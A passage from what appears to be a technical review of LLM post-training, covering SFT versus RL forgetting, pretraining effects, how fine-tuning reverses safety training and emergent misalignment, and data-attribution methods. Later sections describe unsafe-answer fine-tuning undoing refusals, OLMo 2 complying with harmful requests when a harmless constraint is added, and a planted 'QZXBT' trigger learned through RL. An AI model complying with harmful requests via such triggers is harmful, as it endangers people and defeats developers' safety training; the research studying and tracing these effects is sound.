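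Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps add up, and round it only to generate answers. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that each RL step changed only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the rounded weights in Qwen3-1.7B. On a logic puzzle, the rounded copy hardly changed for the first 20 steps.

Two tests support rounding as the main cause of the sparse updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, the sparsity vanished and the model performed just as well. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. Sparse updates therefore can't be why RL works, and they are a poor explanation for why it forgets less.

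Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to change some weights more than others, and that rounding alone doesn't explain this. They use singular value decomposition to approximate each weight matrix from its strongest directions, and call the largest entries of the approximation principal weights. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also barely rotated the strongest directions of each matrix, while SFT rotated them much more.

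Rounding alone could produce some of this pattern, because it hides changes in large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by freezing some weights and training the rest. RL progressed slowest when they trained only the principal half of the weights. When they trained only the small or non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total, RL closely followed the run that trained every weight and reached similar accuracy. This shows that RL can learn efficiently by changing these weights, but they didn't test whether avoiding principal weights protects old abilities.

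### How much better can SFT do?

Critics often fault SFT for poor generalization as well as forgetting. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. Only the skills learned through RL carried over to the new rules. The experiment tested transfer of a new skill, so it doesn't show whether old skills survive. The RL runs also began with SFT, which was necessary for a stable output format.

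Later work traces much of that failure to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to fixed instruction templates, which let a model ignore the instructions. Varied prompts fixed this, and worked-out reasoning helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT and RL also produced comparable maths ability when both used the same number of prompts, though the paper's theoretical analysis still favours RL on unfamiliar prompts.

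Forgetting has been harder to remove. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still measured an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities after SFT. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some studies use one fixed training recipe or choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates preserved more general ability with similar accuracy on the new task.

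Chen and colleagues found otherwise. When they cut the learning rate for Self-SFT tenfold, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same target accuracy, even after ten epochs. Their 7- and 8-billion-weight models lost the points shown in the table above even though they were trained at a learning rate of only 0.000005. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't try an SFT learning rate below 0.00001 on language models, so their comparison doesn't rule out a better setting.

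Forgetting also depends on how well the teacher and student match. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT both learned from Qwen3-32B's answers, but Gemma lost a much wider range of abilities. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gemma's broader forgetting fits the KL account, although Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and so had more abilities to lose.

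Another approach keeps the answers and changes the loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the token's current probability $p$ and treats that factor as a constant. The push on the correct token's logit becomes $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. In the earlier four-token example, the push on token 3 falls from 0.91 to 0.08 and the push on token 4 from 0.99 to 0.01. Unlikely tokens no longer dominate training, which should keep the model closer to where it started. But an unlikely token may be the new fact the example is meant to teach, and the model would learn it very slowly with this loss.

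### Separating the data from the loss

Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of answer source and loss form on the chemistry questions to find out which factor matters more.

| | Fixed answers from elsewhere | Fresh answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct answers | SFT | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Correct and wrong answers | SimPO, a relative of DPO | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the model's latest correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT, so the source of the answers mattered more than the penalties on wrong ones. The answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues sampled new ones at the start of each epoch and trained on them with the ordinary SFT loss. This matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting, whereas Self-SFT, which uses a single batch of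 answers, caused a lot of forgetting.

On-policy distillation is a further test. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The text comes from the student, as in RL, but the teacher supplies detailed targets, as in imitation learning. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt.

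In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the teacher an expert's demonstration. Their method needs no reward, and it learned new tasks better than SFT while forgetting substantially less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback such as error messages. On coding problems, SDPO learned more and forgot less than SFT on successful answers written by the same kind of teacher. It also had a better overall trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO.

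That result didn't hold when training continued over further tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so that can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to a loop in which student and teacher amplify each other's artifacts, and conclude that self-distillation needs stable teacher targets and reliable token-level guidance.

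On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that fine-tuning has erased. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on new material, then distilled it using the checkpoint from before fine-tuning as the teacher. The model regained its old behaviour and kept its new knowledge.

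## How does an earlier training stage limit or speed up a later one?

Two models with the same benchmark score can respond very differently to the same further training. The earlier stages affect how varied a model's answers are and how easily new training disrupts what it has learned, and the score doesn't measure either.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning more damaging

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on the Anthropic-HH dialogues, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2 per cent lower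 on ARC, a set of science questions. It did about as well overall as a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

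Near a minimum of the loss, the damage from fine-tuning grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. Suppose that doubling pretraining lowers the base model's loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the damage from 0.05 to 0.12. The loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.05 to 3.07. If the weights move only half as far, the damage falls to about a quarter in each case, and longer pretraining still helps, lowering the loss after fine-tuning from about 3.01 to 2.98. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone the point at which more pretraining hurts, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task.

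The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run, so they also differ in how far the learning rate had fallen. The small models avoid this confound because each one's learning rate fell to zero. Whether the effect matters for larger models is less clear. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B had been trained on 3,000 tokens per weight. Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights and 5.9 trillion training tokens, is at about 840 tokens per weight. It may be well short of the point where the effect begins if this ratio determines that point, but the experiments don't establish that the ratio does.

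### Pretraining data and what RL reinforces

The pretraining mix can determine which format a model answers in after RL. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses prose. During RL on grade-school maths, a 150-million-weight model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during this switch.

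The format that came to dominate was not always the most common at the start. In one mix, 62 per cent of the model's answers were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM became dominant. Rewards can cause such a switch quickly if the less common format is more accurate. For example, if TinyGSM answers were right 30 per cent of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 answers 10 per cent, and each round of training made the mix of formats match the mix among the correct answers, TinyGSM's share of the two formats would rise from 31 per cent to 58, 80 and then 92 per cent over three rounds.

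But the model didn't always settle on the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the answers started in similar proportions and those in TinyGSM format were still more accurate. This time the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its accuracy fell. The effect of an update depends on the kernel as well as the reward, so extra pretraining on that format may have made updates on one OpenMathInstruct1-style answer carry over more strongly to others.

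A larger model, with a billion weights and pretrained on all three sets, moved towards prose instead of TinyGSM code. With a stronger KL penalty, the smaller model kept some of its prose answers. It reached a similar pass@1, and its pass@64 stayed stable instead of declining.

Pretraining also affects whether RL can extend a model's abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of this length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These results help reconcile the two views of RL discussed earlier. RL made the model favor solutions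 it could already produce when pretraining had covered the problems well, and extended the range of problems it could solve when pretraining had taught only the individual steps.

RL worked on problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if pretraining had included enough examples of that setting. When the new setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1 per cent, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting were all easy two-operation problems. One per cent was still about 100 million tokens, and the threshold may differ for other models and tasks.

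Zhang, Neubig and Yue also divided a compute budget between RL and mid-training, which here meant extra next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20 per cent of the budget for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while using 80 per cent worked better on longer ones. On the longer problems, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. A lack of compute is unlikely to explain this gap, because the RL-only run appears, by the paper's conversion formula, to have used about twice as much compute as the run with only mid-training.

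### A better SFT score can lead to a worse result after RL

Developers often choose the SFT model with the highest score as the starting point for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models. They varied the SFT data and the number of epochs, then ran GRPO and measured accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. SFT scores correlated with final scores (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.78), but the best SFT model was usually not the best after RL. Training for eight epochs gave a better SFT score than training for two on the same data, but a visibly worse result after RL. Training only on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but reduced the later gain from RL.

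One reason may be that GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 30 per cent of the time. A is more accurate, but GRPO can't improve it because none of its groups contain both kinds of answer. With groups of eight, 94 per cent of B's groups do. The difference would show in pass@64, which is 50 per cent for A and almost 100 per cent for B.

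Kang and colleagues tested pass@64 as a predictor of final accuracy, along with the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when the model overfits. They fitted a line to half of the SFT models and used it to predict the final accuracy of the rest. The table shows the share of variance each measure explained ($R^2$).

| Model | What varied in SFT | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
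| Llama3-8B | Amount of data, epochs | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Amount of data, epochs | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no value in the last two rows because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Some of the other values are imprecise, such as those in the second row, where the standard errors are 0.26 for held-out loss and 0.32 for pass@64. The researchers left out Qwen3-4B because its final accuracy was about the same whichever SFT it received, so the measures have been shown to be useful only for models on which the choice of SFT had a clear effect.

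Pass@k is less reliable for comparing SFT losses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with various losses, then gave them identical RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that trained only on tokens the model already gave high probability had the best score after SFT but the worst after RL. Neither pass@k at large k nor majority-vote accuracy always matched the ranking after RL.

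Their alternative, PEAR, gives a token less weight if the model is unlikely to continue as the training answer does. One version multiplies the SFT loss on token $t$ by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_\beta$ the model that wrote the answer, $T$ the answer's length and $\gamma$ a discount of at most 1. Suppose that two tokens remain, to which the writer gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the model in training gives 0.3 and 0.2. With no discount, the weight is 0.06/0.72, or 0.08. SFT then focuses on answers that the model might also produce during RL. In the best case for pass@1, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3 per cent of the puzzles after PEAR and RL, against 13.1 per cent after ordinary SFT and RL.

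Dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token by the probability the model assigns it, may prepare a model for RL less well than the ordinary loss does. In *PriFT* (2026), it produced a stronger SFT model, but that model gained less from RL, especially in pass@16. By contrast, the SFT remedy for DPO made the SFT model slightly worse but the final model better.

### How much supervised training does RL need?

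If RL can find correct reasoning by itself, SFT may only need to teach a usable format. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted errors into solutions to GSM8K problems and trained OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data. After SFT, average pass@2 accuracy fell from 43.6 per cent with correct solutions to 13.8 per cent when every example contained an error. After GRPO, it rose to about 60 per cent at every level of corruption.

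The correlation between SFT accuracy and final accuracy was close to zero, partly because final accuracy hardly varied. The worst version ended only 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions. Before any fine-tuning, the model could already solve 22 per cent of the problems in one attempt, so RL had correct answers to reinforce.

The researchers then replaced the solutions with simple sums in the same layout.

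| SFT data | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full correct solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.3% |

Wrong sums are unlikely to teach more than right ones, so the gap between the last two rows probably reflects variation between runs. But nearly all the other sets of sums, right or wrong, also beat the full solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT provides the form of an answer and RL provides the reasoning. Another possible reason the sums do better is that training on eight short sums leaves the variety of the base model's outputs largely intact, while four epochs on thousands of solutions reduce it.

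Large differences between SFT models can also shrink during RL on other tasks. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three SFT versions of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. Their accuracies were 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 per cent before RL and 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 per cent afterwards.

RL needs more preparation when the starting model rarely produces a usable answer. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to write formal models of business processes. Without SFT on that task, its sampled answers were uniformly poor, so ranking them produced only noise and quality stayed low. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL on search tasks without prior SFT even lowered the share of outputs in a valid format.

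### When later training reverses earlier training

Fine-tuning can quickly undo behaviour from an earlier stage, such as refusing harmful requests. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives two forces that determine how fast this happens. The paper calls an answer aligned if it has whatever property a judge checks for, and tracks the model's probability $S$ of giving an aligned answer.

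The simplest case is a one-token answer with an identity kernel, where a push on one token's logit moves no other logit. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the model's distribution over aligned tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and $\tilde\pi^-$ the same for non-aligned tokens. If $p$ is the distribution of tokens in the new training data, one SFT step changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (\tilde\pi^+_i - \tilde\pi^-_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\,S\textstyle\sum_i (\tilde\pi^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (\tilde\pi^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

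The driving force is positive when the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's own predictions, which the SFT gradient subtracts from the target. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if the probability is spread evenly over ten.

Suppose 90% of the model's answers are aligned and the non-aligned ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. The new data consist only of those non-aligned tokens.

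| Aligned answers | Rebound force | Driving force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 | −0.10 | −0.99 |
| Spread evenly over ten | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The model with the narrow answers loses alignment 5.5 times as fast. If the new data contained only tokens that the model almost never produces, the driving force would be near zero and the ratio would be about 11.

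The rebound force acts only during training, and suitable data can outweigh it. If the new data repeat the narrow model's one aligned token, the driving force is +1 and the total is +0.11, so alignment rises further. The rebound force also doesn't necessarily pull the model back to where it started. In this example, the force is zero when 50 per cent of answers are aligned if those answers are spread over ten tokens, but when 9 per cent are aligned if they are all on one token.

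Huang and colleagues argue that strongly aligned models are easier to reverse. The rebound force, which gives the change in the log-odds of an aligned answer, is indeed stronger in these models. But the resulting change in $S$, the probability of an aligned answer, also depends on the factor $S(1-S)$, which shrinks as $S$ approaches 1. In the narrow case, the rebound force lowers $S$ fastest when $S$ is about 68 per cent, and its effect on $S$ is about 14 times smaller at 99 per cent.

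For whole answers, the formula combines all token positions through the kernel. Applying it to a long training run requires assuming, as Ren and Sutherland do, that the relative influence between examples stays stable. Huang and colleagues rely on the earlier evidence for this assumption and don't measure the kernel in their own models. Their result covers only SFT, not DPO or RL.

### Testing the rebound

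They tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, starting from base models that had received brief instruction training. Each stage used 8,192 examples. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its base version already showed signs of safety training.

| Setting | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Unsafe answers |
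| Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training) | Incorrect or harmful advice | Correct advice |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews, or negative ones | The opposite kind |

In every setting, the models quickly returned to their baseline scores, however long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models lost their bad behaviour within a few steps of training on correct advice. This is weak evidence for a rebound force, because training on the opposite kind of answer should reverse the behaviour even without such a force.

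A better test varied the range of safe answers across four datasets. The narrowest had one fixed refusal for every harmful prompt, and the next had ten stock refusals. The other two had full answers by Qwen3-8B, either as written or reworded in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores. When compared at equal scores, they also lost safety faster in the second stage, even when that stage used ordinary Alpaca instructions, for which the driving force should be small. But the datasets differ in more than variety. For example, a stock refusal is one short sentence, while a full answer can give reasons related to the request.

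### Why relearning is faster

A model whose score has returned to baseline can still retain effects of the first training stage. Huang and colleagues showed this by adding a third stage that repeated the first-stage data. They started it from checkpoints whose scores were within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline, or within 3 points for emergent misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts. Models that had gone through a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and both directions of sentiment.

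Under the simplified formula, two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. Suppose both give aligned answers half the time and spread their non-aligned answers over ten tokens. The training data always use aligned token $a$. If the first model spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten tokens, the total force is 0.10. If the second uses token $a$ for 55 per cent of its aligned answers and nine other tokens for 5 per cent each, the driving force is 0.55, the rebound force is −0.11, and the total is 0.44. The second model's alignment therefore rises more than four times as fast.

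To look for such a difference, Huang and colleagues measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage answers after the second stage had returned the model's score to baseline. In one safety run, the average log-probability per token was −1.15 after 128 first-stage steps and −1.04 after 1,024, compared with −1.38 for the base model. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.32, 0.35 and 0.25. Part of the difference from the base model may come from the second stage, which used the same prompts. The effect of lengthening the first stage is cleaner evidence, but it was less consistent for emergent misalignment, where 1,024 steps left a lower log-probability than 128 in one of three runs.

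The first stage may also have changed the model's hidden features so that aligned examples reinforce one another more strongly. Relearning would then be faster because the kernel had changed, whereas the theory assumes it doesn't change significantly. Such a change is plausible because Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage changed the kernel quickly. Only measuring the kernel before and after the first stage would tell the two explanations apart.

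Under either explanation, two models can score the same on a behavioural test even though one needs far more training than the other to change. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may behave well after developers correct its emergent misalignment, yet become broadly misaligned again after only a few steps of harmful fine-tuning.

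## Can an unexpected behaviour be traced to the examples that caused it?

When a fine-tuned model behaves badly, its developers want to find and remove the training examples responsible. Training-data attribution gives each example an influence score, which estimates how a chosen output would change if the example were left out or given more weight. These scores have located faulty groups of examples in real post-training data. They are less reliable for single examples, partly because an example that matters in one training run may not matter in the next.

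### TracIn: adding up gradient products

The dot product of the loss gradients on an example $p$ and a query $q$ predicts how one training step on $p$ changes the loss on $q$. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these predictions over a training run. The exact version of their method, TracIn, instead adds up how much the loss on $q$ actually falls each time the model trains on $p$. If the model trains on one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss on $q$.

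This would require measuring the query loss after every step, for queries chosen before training. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_p(\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_q(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. A positive score means that training on $p$ lowered the loss on $q$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient products at three checkpoints are 8, 3 and −1. The score is 0.10, so $p$ helped overall, although the last checkpoint alone would suggest that it did slight harm.

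The formula assumes that training takes small steps of plain gradient descent and uses each example once between checkpoints. It needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, so each checkpoint takes roughly as much compute as one pass through the data.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of the images in a standard collection and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. But apart from the learning rate, an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient. So the test shows that mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, and detecting them this way is much easier than linking one example to the model's behaviour on another.

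### Influence functions: correcting for curvature

Influence functions, which come from statistics, ask where training would have ended if one example had counted slightly more. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is zero. Adding a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $p$ disturbs that balance. The weights then shift by some $\delta$ until the gradient is zero again:

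$$H\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}_p = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_p .$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature. The loss on the query therefore changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_q \approx -\varepsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_q^\top H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_p .$$

Dividing by the curvature reduces movement in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the weights, which can reverse a prediction. The earlier gradients were (3, 1) for the training example and (2, −1) for the query, and their plain product is 5. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, the corrected product is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so giving $p$ more weight would raise the query's loss instead of lowering it.

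A fine-tuned language model has rarely reached a minimum, and its Hessian often has no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to every curvature. In this example, a damping of 10 would change the corrected product to +0.2 and reverse the prediction again. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. One such method, EK-FAC, replaces it with smaller matrices for each layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports these computations for models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with 300 million for the largest model before it.

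Influence functions also differ from TracIn in that they estimate the effect of removing an example. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, removing one may change almost nothing, so each copy has a small influence by this measure, while TracIn credits both.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers check whether scores are right by removing some data and training again. In one common check, they remove many random subsets in turn, retrain the model each time, and compare the predicted losses with the measured ones. The rank correlation between the two is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing. In another check, they remove the highest-scoring examples and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random.

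Retraining introduces noise because the same data in a different order produce a different model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this by fixing the starting weights and data order, then estimating how that particular model would have turned out with less data. The method treats how much each example counts in training as an adjustable number and differentiates the final loss with respect to that number through every training step.

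For plain gradient descent, a related formula shows what this adds to TracIn. Removing $p$ from step $t$ changes the loss on $q$ at the end of training by about

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_q(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla\mathcal{L}_p(\theta_t).$$

Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrinks or amplifies the earlier change. At a learning rate of 0.01, a change along a direction with curvature 10 shrinks by a tenth at every step, so 0.5 per cent remains after 50 steps. With curvature 0.1, 95 per cent remains. TracIn does not account for how later training alters an example's effect.

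When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA and removed random sets of 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97. EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, because the effects of removing many examples don't add up. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

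### Why cheaper estimates fail

The best-known negative results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with ordinary instructions, and looked for the training examples that most influenced the trained models' harmful answers. When half of the data were harmful, the top-ranked example was usually harmful too. When only 8 per cent were harmful, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7 per cent of the time for Llama, no better than chance. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts ranked a harmful example first 98 per cent of the time.

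This comparison favours representations, because Li and colleagues counted any harmful example as a correct answer and didn't retrain to find out which ones mattered. The harmful examples were certainly responsible as a group, since Llama complied with 90 per cent of harmful test requests after training on the mixture and with 0.5 per cent after training on ordinary instructions alone. But finding examples of the same kind is easier than finding those with the largest effect. The retraining tests in *MAGIC* are better evidence that common approximations can fail on language models.

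One cause is that the formulas describe the wrong optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single training steps, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the results with two estimates. One estimate assumed plain gradient descent, while the other followed AdamW, the optimizer used to train the model. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the true effects for Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions.

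| Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helps at every learning rate, but the estimates are good only when the learning rate is very small. Larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run.

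### The same example can help early and hurt later

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show that an example's influence can change sign during training. They trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. At first, training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made those predictions worse.

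Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. When the researchers removed an example only for short periods, the effect was largest when its estimated influence peaked. They also found that influence changed sign during the pretraining of Pythia language models. For instance, opening and closing brackets first helped the model predict each other, then later made those predictions worse. A score summed over the whole run can hide such changes because the early help and later harm cancel.

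Long runs are difficult even for exact methods. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the running gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, and nearly half of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size made the scores finite but not useful, with an LDS of about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

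Even accurate scores applied to only one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same text blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. The ranking of whole types of data was much more stable. Worked examples were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all the worked examples, the larger model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. The worked examples shared the test's format, so the model may have needed them for the format as much as for the arithmetic.

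### A fault in real preference data

A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, shows what tracing groups of examples can achieve. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that after DPO, the 7-billion-weight model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It refused the same requests without the added instruction, and the SFT model refused them with or without it.

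Xiao and Aranguri traced the bad behaviour without using gradients. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they fed both answers to the SFT model and subtracted its average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one. The difference approximates the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They built a similar vector for the behaviour from 150 prompts, using the new compliant answers and the old refusals, and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched it.

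In many of the top-ranked pairs, a compliant answer to a harmful request was marked as preferred over a refusal. An automated grader had chosen the preferred answers, and nobody had planted the errors. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by about 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78 per cent, but this also added thousands of examples that teach refusal, so it is a weaker measure of how much harm the original pairs had done. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge, and both interventions worked better with this ranking than with either alternative.

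### Tracing a behaviour learned through RL

In RL, the training examples are rollouts that the model generates during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution with a planted behaviour. A short SFT stage taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". Some rollouts containing the string then received a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. The cause of the behaviour was known because, in an earlier, similar set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

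Several gradient-based methods scored over four times better than chance at finding it, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. This is because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, which the bonus created. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but among those steps they did no better than chance.

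Comparing individual rollouts within a group was also unreliable. One gradient-direction method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs, where 0.5 is chance, and the second model's score fell to 0.53 on a fresh set of its rollouts. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens consistently matched the behaviour, which suggests that tracing tokens may work better than tracing whole answers. The study covers one small model and an artificial trigger, but its control for gradient size should apply to other RL work, such as *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses attribution to filter out rollouts with possibly spurious reasoning.

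### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

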